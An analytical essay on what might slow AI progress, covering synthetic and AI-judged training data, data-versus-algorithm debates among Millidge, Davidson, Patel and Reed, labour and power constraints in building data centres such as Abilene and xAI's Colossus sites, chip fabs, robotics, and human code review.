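The simplest substitute is to have a model, instead of an expert, pick the better of two answers. Lambert estimates that a human judgement costs $1 to $10 or more and an AI judgement less than a cent, so 100,000 comparisons would cost at least $100,000 from people and under $1,000 from a model. Models only became reliable enough to do this when they were about as good as GPT-4.

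Human ratings are noisy but have little consistent bias, so collecting more of them helps. A model's ratings are more consistent, but they repeat the same biases, such as a preference for its own writing, however many are collected. Lambert cites research in which the best results came from sending most comparisons to AI and the hard ones to people. Laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

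A model can also write the answers. It attempts a problem many times, a checker throws out the wrong attempts, and the laboratory trains on the rest. How well this works depends mostly on the checker. If a model gets 20% of its attempts right, a perfect checker leaves only right answers, but one that accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones leaves a set in which 53% are right.

Critics worry about "model collapse", where a model repeatedly trained on its own output loses rare facts and accumulates small errors. Lambert considers this worry outdated because laboratories can avoid collapse by using strict filters, several different source models, and some human data. That human data can be old.

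Weaker models can learn by copying a stronger model's answers, but the laboratory with the best model has nothing stronger to copy. Self-distillation offers a way round this. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, used it to train its Composer 2.5 model. A judge checked the model's attempts against a list of common bugs and inserted a hint wherever it found one. Training then pushed the model, without the hint, towards what it would have written with the hint. In a common version of this method, the training signal for each token is

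log p(token with hint) − log p(token without hint)

If the hint raises a token's probability from 10% to 60%, the signal is +1.8, and training makes that token more likely. If the hint lowers it from 20% to 1%, the signal is −3.0. The model gets feedback on every token without an expert writing out the correct solution, but someone still has to know which bugs to look for. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 made training data for a stronger model, but people had already described the bad behaviour it was working on and built tests for it.

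### Self-play, and why mathematics and code come first

In self-play, a model practises against copies of itself, and the rules of the game determine who won. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess this way in four hours of training, according to Transformer. A later program, EfficientZero, could probably beat a novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after both had played for two hours. It learned more from those two hours because it simulated dozens of games for each step it took in the real one.

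The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discusses this example in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* and suggests that language models might do something similar, building practice environments out of a little real experience and then training in them. He calls this dreaming, and says the idea is speculative because the world is much harder to simulate than a game. More modestly, he expects that once AI is good enough at coding, it will build the copies of websites and office software that suppliers now make largely by hand.

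Substitutes for expert data work best in mathematics and code because software can check the answers, and checking is usually easier than solving. Patel argues that easy checking isn't enough. It is easy to check whether an AI ordered the right item from a website, yet models have learned to use websites much more slowly than to code. He mentions other possible causes, such as a shortage of good visual data, but thinks people underrate the importance of repetition. A thousand agents can practise on identical copies of a codebase, whereas Amazon would block a thousand agents that kept trying the same checkout.

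Court cases and elections take months or years to produce a result, and nobody can rerun them a thousand times with one decision changed. Some AI research, such as testing changes to frontier pre-training, has the same problems.

### Millidge's claim about past progress

Forecasters often divide the sources of AI progress into more compute and "algorithmic progress", which is whatever compute doesn't explain. The researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of this algorithmic progress comes from better data. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model with practically the same design and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3 is far better, and he thinks this is almost entirely because its training data is larger and much closer to the tasks people test.

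Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence, and proposes testing an old and a new model design by training each on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Patel's site, reports a similar experiment. The experimenters took one public model design and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks and calculated how much less compute a newer design or dataset needed to match an older one. Better data cut the compute by a factor of 12.0, and better designs by a factor of 3.7.

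The total gain does not divide neatly between design and data. If the two gains multiplied, the newest design and dataset together would cut compute by a factor of 44, but the measured combined gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years.

The models were also tiny. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, while the example frontier run used 5 × 10²⁶, 50 million times as many. Small models have little capacity to spare for junk data, so they gain more from careful selection, while many design improvements only make a clear difference in large runs. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the last decade's efficiency gains in pre-training to innovations that help more as compute grows. So Millidge is probably right that data deserves much of the credit, but the three-to-one ratio may not hold for frontier models.

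Even if the ratio held, it wouldn't show that experts produced the gains, because the newer datasets were mostly better selections from the same crawl of the web. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that automated researchers could make this kind of progress themselves, by training models on different selections and keeping whichever works best.

Millidge's claim also covers the later stages of training, where laboratories pay experts for questions, answers and environments, but the experiment didn't test those stages. If he is right about them too, part of the past rate of algorithmic progress came from doctors and programmers writing down what they know, which AI researchers can't speed up just by thinking faster. That is a problem for forecasts, which often assume that AI researchers will continue this progress at a higher speed. Millidge now expects AGI (artificial general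 intelligence) somewhat later, because a system that needs so much hand-made data seems to lack some basic ability to learn. He also sees signs that real algorithmic improvements have started to contribute more.

### Davidson's argument

Tom Davidson of Forethought accepts that much of the measured progress may come from improvements in data. In September 2026 he looked for data bottlenecks that could stop a software intelligence explosion, in which AI doing AI research speeds up progress without more or better chips. He concluded that the bottlenecks would slow the explosion but probably not stop it.

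Davidson is least confident about the period before AI matches human researchers, which he says he hasn't focused on. AI systems have plenty of code to learn from but little data that demonstrates research taste. If skills learned in one environment don't carry over well to others, a laboratory may have to build environments for most parts of a researcher's job, or record researchers' screens. The industry is in this period now, so the optimistic part of his argument applies only after AI has caught up. Even then, he expects people to keep doing the tasks that have little data for a while, because they would still be much better at them.

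Davidson doesn't expect the quantity of data to be a problem after parity. Better software achieves the same capability with less compute and less data. Researchers also need more experiments to find improvements, but they can reuse the same data in each one.

Davidson describes a "human-quality ceiling", roughly the best data that a laboratory can easily get from experts or their existing work. Filtering out junk and replacing crowd workers with specialists both move data towards this ceiling. Getting above it is harder, because AI has to make better examples than any it has seen, for instance by thinking about a problem for a long time and training the next model to reach the same answer quickly. He thinks this will work, since experts can already set problems that they can check but not solve. But it takes scarce compute, so he expects progress to slow when AI passes the ceiling. The effect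 may be small, because data in many areas is already near the ceiling and progress there may not have slowed.

He calls the coverage problem the "paradigm tax". Today's models can work with the transformer because they were trained on millions of tutorials, forum answers and codebases that use it. If an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist yet. The AI can write up its invention, but current models learn poorly from a handful of documents. So AI might reach parity using methods that people invented, then fall below parity when it switches to its own. A laboratory could address this by generating a large and varied set of examples, or by finding ways for models to learn from fewer. It could also avoid the new methods, but that would slow progress too.

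Davidson would be surprised if these problems together made the explosion take more than twice as long.

### Whether the handicap stays the same

Davidson says the intelligence explosion would still accelerate because data problems would slow each step by about the same proportion. In his example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make each step 50% longer, the steps take six months and one and a half months, so the second still takes a quarter as long as the first.

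The handicap doesn't have to be exactly equal. Let T₁ and T₂ be the lengths of two successive steps without data problems, and h₁ and h₂ the factors by which data problems lengthen them. Progress still accelerates if

h₂ / h₁ < T₁ / T₂

In the example, the right-hand side is 4, so the handicap can grow almost fourfold from one step to the next. The table adds a third step that would take a quarter of a month.

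| Handicap | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 1 month | 0.25 months |
| Always 1.5 | 6 months | 1.5 months | 0.4 months |
| Starts at 1.5 and doubles | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| Starts at 1.5 and quadruples | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

So the argument is quite robust for someone who already expects steps to shorten this sharply, but much weaker for someone who expects mild acceleration. If each step took 90% as long as the one before, a handicap that grew by a little over 11% a step would stop the acceleration.

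The handicap might shrink. The body of Forethought's essay says a laboratory faces it only once, because a model that can learn one unfamiliar method from few examples can learn the next one too, although the essay's summary says the handicap returns with each new paradigm. A footnote adds that data quality may have been getting harder to improve for years as it neared the ceiling. In that case the past trend already includes the slowdown, and getting past the ceiling would make progress easier than the trend suggests.

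But the handicap might also grow. Experts can check some work that they couldn't have done themselves, but presumably less and less of it as AI gets further ahead. AI judges could take over, but their biases would get into the data and then into the next generation of judges. One reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that good taste in a fast-changing field requires learning from few examples, so progress might not accelerate at all until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. In that case, the handicap would hold AI back before AI could make up for it. Nobody seems to have measured how the handicap changes from one step to the next, and that would be hard to do before AI is inventing major methods of its own.

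### How much data AI needs to learn a skill

Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the need for data is large and lasting. He estimates that a person hears and reads around 200 million tokens by adulthood, whereas frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A model trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens uses 50,000 to 500,000 times as much data as a person. He thinks teaching a model each new skill, even one as ordinary as turning old documents into neat Word files, takes at least hundreds of experts to write examples and rubrics.

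Larger models need less data, but Patel calculates that size alone can't close the gap. A widely used formula for a model's error is

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and the other letters are constants. If the second and third terms start out equal, an infinitely large model would remove the second, so the third could double without making the error any worse. With β at about 0.28, that means 2^(1/0.28), or roughly 12, times less data. Patel's own figure is about 10, which is tiny next to a gap of 50,000. This rules out closing the gap by making current models bigger, but it doesn't rule out a different way of learning, which is what Davidson expects AI researchers to find.

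Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, considers it very implausible that automated AI researchers that learn less efficiently than children could work out how to make models learn on the job as well as humans do, a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He also argues that laboratories don't act as if they expect this to happen. Automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides, so he infers that laboratories that pay for such training expect models to keep learning badly on the job. I think the second argument is weak, because a laboratory can also sell a model that makes good slides. Patel isn't predicting a permanent need for experts, since he thought human-level learning on the job might take another 5 to 10 years.

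Tom Reed (2026), a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that for most tasks the data doesn't exist, so learning more efficiently from data won't help. Programmers leave behind the code itself, but most other people leave only descriptions of their work. He compares training on these descriptions to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

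Reed doesn't think simulation can replace expert data, because an AI that has never done a task can't tell whether its simulation of it is any good. Even in coding, he notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark. In business and politics, some of the information needed doesn't exist until customers or voters choose.

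Much of this concerns what AI could do outside AI research. In his essay, Reed says he thinks automated AI research wouldn't quickly lead to superintelligence in every field. The missing data is less of an obstacle inside a laboratory, where AI can watch real experiments succeed or fail. But Reed told Transformer that AI research itself involves many skills that people learn through experience and have never written down, and that some of the data would have to come from studies nobody has run yet. Davidson could reply that a laboratory can run such studies, though some would take months.

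Davidson responds to the wider problem by arguing that learning methods generalise well, even though the models they train generalise badly. For example, AlphaZero's learning method can master both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. AI researchers could develop learning methods on some digital tasks, test them on very different ones such as accounting software or World of Warcraft, and keep the methods that work on both. Reed doubts that researchers could choose the right method without a varied set of real problems. The history of AlphaZero and the transformer supports Davidson here, but even an excellent learning method needs data. Davidson agrees that AI will need real-world data for real-world jobs, so the remaining dispute is mostly about how long that data will take to collect.

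Self-driving cars are the usual example of slow data collection. According to Transformer, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say the technology followed a path similar to AlphaZero's but has taken decades instead of hours, because safety and practical problems limit how fast each version can learn. Patel adds that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier life.

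Narayanan expects the same in offices. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he says that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by working inside real organisations, which limits how fast it learns. He and Kapoor also argue, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI spreads slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They found about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques.

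Driving is unusually hard to learn by trial and error because a mistake can kill somebody, whereas a failed experiment on a small model only wastes a little compute. The difficulty of self-driving is therefore a good reason for caution about surgery or running a factory, but much weaker evidence about how fast AI could learn to do AI research.

### Recording 1,000 people for each job

Davidson thinks the real-world data could come quickly if everybody cooperated. For each job, 1,000 people would record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras for four months, which would give about 333 years of experience per job. Covering 1,000 jobs would take a million people. At $10,000 per person, that would cost $10 billion, about a quarter of what Anthropic spends on compute in a year.

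Whether 333 years of recordings is enough depends on how efficiently the AI learns. If a new employee takes six months to become useful, the recordings contain about 670 times as much experience as that employee needed, which would be far more than enough for an AI that learned as well as a person. An AI that needed 50,000 times as much experience as a person, the low end of the gap implied by Patel's figures, would need 25,000 years of recordings, or 75,000 people per job. That probably overstates the problem, because a model that has finished its general training may need much less extra data to learn one job. But the plan still depends on researchers having already found a much better way for AI to learn.

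Companies may also refuse to take part, because their data often gives them an advantage over competitors. Davidson imagines three sandwich companies that each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, but the third would control the one scarce resource and keep $4, leaving $1 for the other two to share. So no two of them would want to sell without the third. Even if all three were about to sell, at least one would get no more than $3 and could get $4 by holding out. Davidson thinks it more likely that a company would have an AI trained on its own data that works only for that company. Once one firm in a competitive industry had such an AI, the others would find it hard to hold out. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion.

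Reed had already explained to Transformer why he expected a project like this to take longer, using the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. If every TSMC employee wore a camera, narrated their work and answered the AI's questions, Reed suspects that it would take months to collect enough data to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that researchers would then need time to learn how to use this new kind of data. He thinks delays like these could add several years to the process.

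If each round took four months of recording and two months of training and testing, two rounds would fit into Davidson's year, and six would take three years. Neither Davidson nor Reed gives much reason to expect a particular number of rounds. Current experience favours Reed, since Transformer reports that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for today's training methods. Davidson is counting on better methods, which could need fewer rounds and learn from messier data. But he agrees that some skills would take longer because they are specific to one role, and the AI would have to learn them by following the one person who does the job, as an apprentice does.

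## Building data centres and making chips

AI laboratories still depend on a lot of manual work. Building a large data centre takes thousands of workers, and running it takes a much smaller group. The chips come from factories with skilled staff. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to automate manual work later than office work, partly because companies keep far fewer records of manual work.

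### From bare land to a working cluster

One of the best-documented sites is in Abilene, Texas. It is part of Stargate, a $500 billion programme by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build data centres for OpenAI. A company called Crusoe develops the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The eight buildings are nearly identical, with about 50,000 Nvidia chips in each. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the site's IT power, the power available to the computers, at 824 megawatts (MW). Cooling and other equipment bring the total to about 1,200 MW.

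According to Mortenson's *Abilene Data Center Development*, the contractor has been working on transmission lines and substations for the campus since 2022, two years before work on the buildings began.

In March 2024 about 25 people, including architects, engineers and contractors, met at Crusoe's San Francisco office to plan the buildings, according to ENR's *Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job*. Structural engineers had two weeks to produce the designs for the steel order and less than six to finish the detailed models, so that steel could reach the site within the first three months. Texas approved a 360 MW gas power plant for the site six days after Crusoe applied, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The city also handled permits quickly, according to Bernstein's *Crusoe Energy’s West Texas Data Center Projects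 Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration* (2026).

Machine operators began clearing the land at the end of May 2024, and the first structures started to go up in September. Workers enclosed each of the first two buildings in less than eight weeks by hanging 672 prefabricated wall panels, at 15 to 20 a day. The panels came in only four types, so the crews could repeat the same few steps.

Most of the labour goes into fitting out the inside of the building. Electricians bring power from the substation to the racks, and pipefitters install the loops of chilled water that carry the heat away. Each building has four data halls, and a hall takes about 10 months from the start of work until the power is on. Different crews work in different halls at the same time. When a crew finishes its part of hall A, it moves to hall C, while the crew from hall B moves to hall D.

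Technicians then install the server racks, connect them and test the whole system. The first racks reached Abilene in June 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that building 1 was fully running by late September, about 16 months after land clearing began. When it has no better information about a site, Epoch AI assumes that interior work, rack installation and networking take 150 days from the finished roof to the start of operation.

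| Step | Main workers | Time at Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Line workers, substation crews | Began in 2022; second substation looked complete in July 2026 |
| Design | Architects, engineers | About 3 months before land clearing, then alongside it |
| Ground and foundations | Machine operators, concrete crews | About 3 months |
| Enclosing a building | Panel installers | Under 8 weeks |
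| Electrical and cooling work | Electricians, pipefitters | Most of the 10 months per hall |
| Racks, network and testing | Technicians | About 3 months for the first building |

The steps overlap, so the times don't add up to the total. Crusoe built the gas plant while other crews worked on the halls. According to Cleanview, satellite images suggest that the turbines took 13 months, from December 2024 to January 2026. Even a finished building may not run reliably at first. During its first winter, the site went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

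### Workers and hours per megawatt

Crusoe (2025) reported about 2,000 people on the Abilene site each day in March 2025, when it expanded the project from two buildings to eight. Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025) gives a figure of more than 5,600 a day. *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene*, by Oracle's Souders (2026), mentions "up to 9,000 workers onsite to date", which could mean the most on site at one time or everyone who had worked there so far. The daily peak was therefore probably between 5,600 and 9,000.

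These people had worked 1.2 million hours by February 2025, as Crusoe's chief executive told Brown, and nearly 20 million by June 2026. Dividing the later figure by the site's IT power gives the labour per megawatt:

20,000,000 hours / 824 MW ≈ 24,000 hours per MW

That is about 12 years of full-time work per megawatt. The true figure is higher, because crews were still finishing at least four of the buildings in June. The count presumably also leaves out factory work, and the main electrical contractor, Rosendin, prefabricated 60% of the electrical infrastructure.

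At 24,000 hours per megawatt, a site with 1,000 MW of IT power would need 24 million hours of labour, or 8,000 people working 60 hours a week for 50 weeks. Labour is still a small share of the cost. If an hour costs $75 with overheads, 20 million hours cost $1.5 billion, about 5% of the $31.2 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the whole site. Spread over five years of use, the site's total cost is about $520 million a month. A developer could therefore double everybody's pay and roughly break even if doing so got the site running three months sooner.

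### xAI's faster sites

xAI has built faster. Elon Musk said that its first cluster in Memphis, Colossus, took 122 days from start to finish, according to Fortune (2024). It had 100,000 Nvidia chips. Lockwood, citing Nvidia, adds that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

xAI saved time partly by skipping some of the steps that Abilene had to go through. It took over a former Electrolux factory, as NPR (2024) reported, so it already had a building. It also started before the grid was ready. The local utility has to study each request for power and had to schedule construction of a new substation, and meanwhile xAI ran temporary generators, according to Fortune (2025).

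xAI's second Memphis site is larger than Abilene. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, land clearing began next to an existing building at the end of February 2025. The site had 239 MW of IT power by October, 490 MW by April 2026 and 946 MW by June, less than 16 months after clearing began. Abilene took about 29 months to reach 824 MW, although work on six of its eight buildings began only in March 2025.

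xAI doesn't seem to have published a peak number of building workers. A company post quoted in *Elon Musk's xAI celebrates nearly 3,000 headcount at Memphis site* puts its local workforce at almost 3,000, but that includes engineers and cooks as well as electricians and construction workers.

Even xAI took longer than expected to build its Colossus 2 data centre. In September 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis thought it could reach a gigawatt within about three months, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. It took until roughly June 2026. The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power.

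Repetition doesn't seem to have made the buildings at Abilene much faster to construct. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists March 2025 to March 2026 for building 3's structure. Epoch AI estimates that buildings 3 and 4 were running by late May 2026. *Crusoe Touts 5 Gigawatts of Data Centers, Pauses Wyoming Site* (Bass, 2026) reports that Crusoe still counted only two buildings as running on 9 June, so the estimate may be slightly early. By 10 September Oracle had delivered six. Buildings 3 and 4 therefore took 14 to 18 months, about as long as building 1. Additional workers let Crusoe construct more buildings at the same time.

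### Power, equipment and permission

Many of the longest waits have little to do with a shortage of construction workers. In Northern Virginia, the time to connect a data centre to the grid has grown from two years to as much as seven, Cleanview reports, and Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests after demand overwhelmed it. Stargate's developers have tried to avoid the queue by building their own power plants. But the wait for the most efficient gas turbines has also reached seven years in some cases, so Crusoe bought smaller turbines derived from jet engines.

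Crusoe's approach at Abilene, which included building a power plant, didn't clearly save time. Amazon began building a data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at around the same time and used grid power. Cleanview estimates that it passed one gigawatt in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much. Crusoe's approach also costs more, at $19.2 billion per gigawatt excluding chips, compared with $9–11 billion for a typical building without its own power plant.

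Opponents can delay a project no matter how many workers are available. New Mexico's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline for another Stargate site in March 2026. In New Jersey, opponents have repeatedly blocked an air permit for engines that would power a data centre for Microsoft. Lordstown, Ohio, where SoftBank plans a small Stargate data centre, has banned future ones, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

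Developers can sometimes avoid slow approvals or restrictions by building elsewhere. xAI put the gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that if one state or country restricts automated industry, the building will move to another, which will collect the profits.

Customers also change their minds. OpenAI dropped a planned 900 MW expansion at Abilene in 2026, and Crusoe paused work on a 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming at the request of a customer it didn't name. Neither decision necessarily reduced total computing capacity. OpenAI said it would put the capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the Abilene expansion, which should be running by late 2027 according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*. Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and economic growth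 as possible limits on future compute, but don't mention construction workers.

### Whether there are enough electricians

Rosendin's president, Justin Tinoco, told Bernstein that Crusoe had electrical gear delivered early to the Abilene site, where it was "waiting for our electricians to go install it". This was deliberate, since leaving a transformer in a yard is cheaper than leaving a crew idle. But it means that labour, not supply, limited the speed of at least some of the electrical work.

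One of Rosendin's managers told ENR in 2025 that the company hadn't struggled to fill its crews, which it recruited from California to Maine. Its workforce at Abilene peaked at about 1,800 skilled workers, and its West Texas crews have come from 37 states. A contractor that recruits that widely has probably used up the local supply, so the same approach might not work for ten sites at once. Stargate's other six US sites have about 8.4 gigawatts planned. If they needed Rosendin's trades in the same proportion to capacity as Abilene and all peaked together, they would need around 12,600 of these workers, and Stargate is only one of several such programmes.

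Chow (2026), in *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs*, found signs that employers were demanding more of the workers they had. A truck driver who is suing two contractors alleges that one of the Abilene sites was understaffed when a falling chain hit him on the head. An electrician there said he worked 60-hour weeks, and Scott Durbin, a union electrical worker in Virginia, said such weeks are now common on data-centre jobs. In 2025 three workers at Abilene suffered leg fractures. One was hit by 1,400 pounds of glass panels, which fell while employees were "in a rush", according to the subcontractor.

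Souders replies that Abilene's injury rate is about 2.5 times lower than the industry's. Oracle declined to give Chow the data behind that figure, and injury logs in this industry are self-reported, so it is hard to know who is right. In any case, developers can't speed up construction much by making the same people work longer. To build much faster, they would need more workers or less work per megawatt.

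Prefabrication already reduces the work on site. Rosendin makes standard electrical units in a factory and plugs them in at Abilene, and it uses only two designs for all the underground electrical racks. Workers still have to make the units, but they can do so indoors, in a place where nobody has to recruit thousands of people for a single project.

### Keeping the machines running

A finished data centre needs few people. Microsoft told NPR that it employs about 50 per facility. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reports that Crusoe expected more than 100 full-time jobs at Abilene, including data-centre technicians, turbine operators and maintenance workers. That estimate predates the site's expansion to eight buildings. If staffing grew in proportion, the whole site would need about 400 people. They would work roughly 800,000 hours a year, or 4% of the hours spent building the site up to June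 2026.

Software can often keep a training run going when hardware fails, but technicians still have to replace faulty parts such as cables. Other staff maintain the pumps and chillers and test the cooling water. In Meta's Llama 3 run, hardware problems interrupted training about six times a day on 16,000 chips. At the same rate per chip, Abilene's 400,000 chips would have around 150 such faults a day. If a third of those faults needed two hours of physical work each, repairs would take 100 hours a day, which a staff of 400 could easily handle.

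If nobody did these repairs, the site would wear down slowly. If each of those 50 daily repairs involved a server with eight chips, and the server stayed off, the site would lose 0.1% of its chips a day, or almost a tenth in 100 days. As long as nothing more serious went wrong with the power or cooling, an AI system could probably finish a training run of that length without any technicians, but it couldn't carry on like that for years.

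The newest chips may fail more or less often than Meta's did, so these numbers are only a rough guide. But they suggest that upkeep is a poor reason to expect slow progress. Upkeep still needs human workers because robots can't yet do the whole job, but there are enough people to do it, and they work while the computers run.

### Chip factories

A chip factory takes longer to build than a data centre and is harder to staff. TSMC began work on its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. In 2023 it postponed the opening, saying that too few local workers had the expertise to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to train them. TSMC knew how to build such factories because it had built many in Taiwan, but it had to send people to Arizona to pass on that knowledge.

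Much of what these workers know is about particular machines, and they learn it by seeing what goes wrong. A manual can give the correct temperature for a process, but an engineer may also know which small drifts are harmless and which will spoil a batch. A wafer (the disc of silicon on which the factory makes chips) goes through hundreds of steps over months, so someone who changes an early step may wait weeks to find out whether it helped. An AI system would face the same wait, even if it could think of the change in a second.

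According to Transformer, Tom Reed counts chip production and running computing clusters the size of small cities among the skills an AI needs for AI research. He doubts that an AI could quickly learn the work of TSMC's staff from recordings. I think his list is too broad if the question is whether a laboratory can train its next model, because the laboratory can keep buying chips from existing factories run by human staff. His argument is much stronger for an AI that has to expand chip production, because it then needs new factories and people who know how to run them.

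### People directed by AI

AI could make building workers more productive before it replaces them. Davidson and Hadshar imagine workers who wear cameras and microphones while an AI watches and advises them, and who follow plans that the AI adjusts as the work goes on. They estimate the gain in physical output from three factors:

- about 2 times from bringing ordinary workers closer to the level of the best ones
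- about 3 times from running every organisation as well as the best
- about 2 times from office workers moving into manual jobs

These factors multiply to 12, which *The Industrial Explosion* rounds to about 10. Its forum version predicts this gain within a few years.

The first factor rests mostly on studies of workers within the same firm, which found that the very best produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Some of that difference comes from strength and years of practice, which an earpiece can't supply. The second factor compares average firms with top ones, and Abilene's contractors are presumably close to the top already. Tinoco says the project went three or four times faster than anyone else's, although he has an interest in saying so. The third factor would take time, since former accountants would need training and electrical work often requires a licence. Davidson and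 Hadshar describe their essay as a rough research note. For a site like Abilene, I expect a gain much closer to twofold than tenfold.

AI may help most with planning. The Abilene team once had to swap some equipment, which could have delayed the project by 154 days. Eighty-four office staff worked on changes to the plan, and together the companies cut the delay to 28 days. An AI that could rework the drawings and schedules overnight might have cut it further, even with installation going no faster. It could also save some of the three months between the first design meeting and land clearing. After that, the people on site would still need most of a year.

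### Robots

Binder argues that the machines for automating physical work largely exist but lack a mind to control them. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over 50 years. People have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. So machines can do skilled work under competent control, and an AI that could do every remote job should be able to provide that control.

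Companies used remote control only where a person couldn't go, though. That may be because they still had to pay the operator, or because working through a machine was slower. If it was slower, a better controller alone wouldn't be enough.

Robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but work in a half-built data hall is much harder. An electrician there may have to pull a heavy cable through a crowded space, notice that the drawing is wrong, and talk to the pipefitter who is in the way. Abilene's design might help robots a little, because its layout is so repetitive that a person who takes 20 steps into a data hall has seen all of it. Swapping parts in a finished server hall should be easier still, since the floor is flat and the racks are identical.

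The cost of robots is less of a problem. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-size one. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock, as fast as a person, could pay for itself in six weeks by replacing labour that costs $30 an hour. At a quarter of that speed, it would still take only 24 weeks. But a robot that needs a person's help every few minutes saves nothing, and these prices don't include the intelligence it would need to work without that help.

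### An industrial explosion

If robots could do all physical work, they could also build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar use the term "industrial explosion" for the growth that might follow. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that fully automated factories, using current physical technology and plenty of AI labour, could double it in about a year.

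They expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. Based on how costs fell in other industries, they think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If the first doublings take a year each and it takes n of them to double the rate, the first n take n years, the next n take half as long, and so on:

n + n/2 + n/4 + … = 2n years

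So this process would end in very fast growth after about two years if n is 1, and ten years if n is 5. No real process could keep halving its doubling time forever. Davidson and Hadshar point to fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, as evidence that something with a brain can copy itself that quickly. But fruit flies can't make computer chips, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that the example may be too limited.

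Binder estimated a similar starting speed using a different method. He used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and all output was reinvested. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. If only half of output was reinvested, it would double every 20 months. He assumed no new technology and used production methods from 2017, so AI inventions could make growth faster.

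These speeds apply to an economy that is already automated. Getting there would take several years in Binder's model. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, since power plants are expensive and there would be very few robots to build them at first. In the meantime, investors would compete for construction workers, and he thinks more people might go into factories, so an early industrial explosion could increase the demand for electricians.

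Binder argues that if some tasks can't be automated, the people freed from other tasks can do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The arithmetic is right if people can move freely between tasks. But if the last task is adjusting a chip factory's machines, most of the freed workers won't know how to do it, and TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that teaching them takes a while. Binder could reply that a few years is a short delay for a change on this scale.

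But a few years is a long time for a laboratory that hopes to train a new model every few months. Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion and to go more slowly at first, because millions of copies of a new AI system can start work at once, while robots would take years to produce in the millions even with a perfect design. On their account, people will still be building data centres when AI research first speeds up, but this will limit the research only to the extent that it needs more chips than the laboratories already have.

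## Human review and approval

Even when a laboratory has enough chips, some work has to wait for a person to take responsibility for it. Engineers approve changes to the code, research leaders decide which projects get chips, and executives decide whether to train a larger model, release it or stop. AI could already do some of this. People remain involved partly because AI still makes mistakes, and partly because companies and governments don't want to leave certain decisions to it.

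### How reviewers fall behind

A programmer or an agent submits a code change as a pull request. One or more colleagues read it, ask for corrections and approve it before it becomes part of the shared code. Reviewers could keep up fairly easily when people wrote everything by hand, because writing code took much longer than reading it, but agents have removed most of the writing time.

Suppose a team can review 120 changes a day. In the simplest model of a queue, which treats the team as one reviewer and lets changes arrive at random, the average time from submission to approval, in working days, is

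1 / (reviews possible per day − changes submitted per day)

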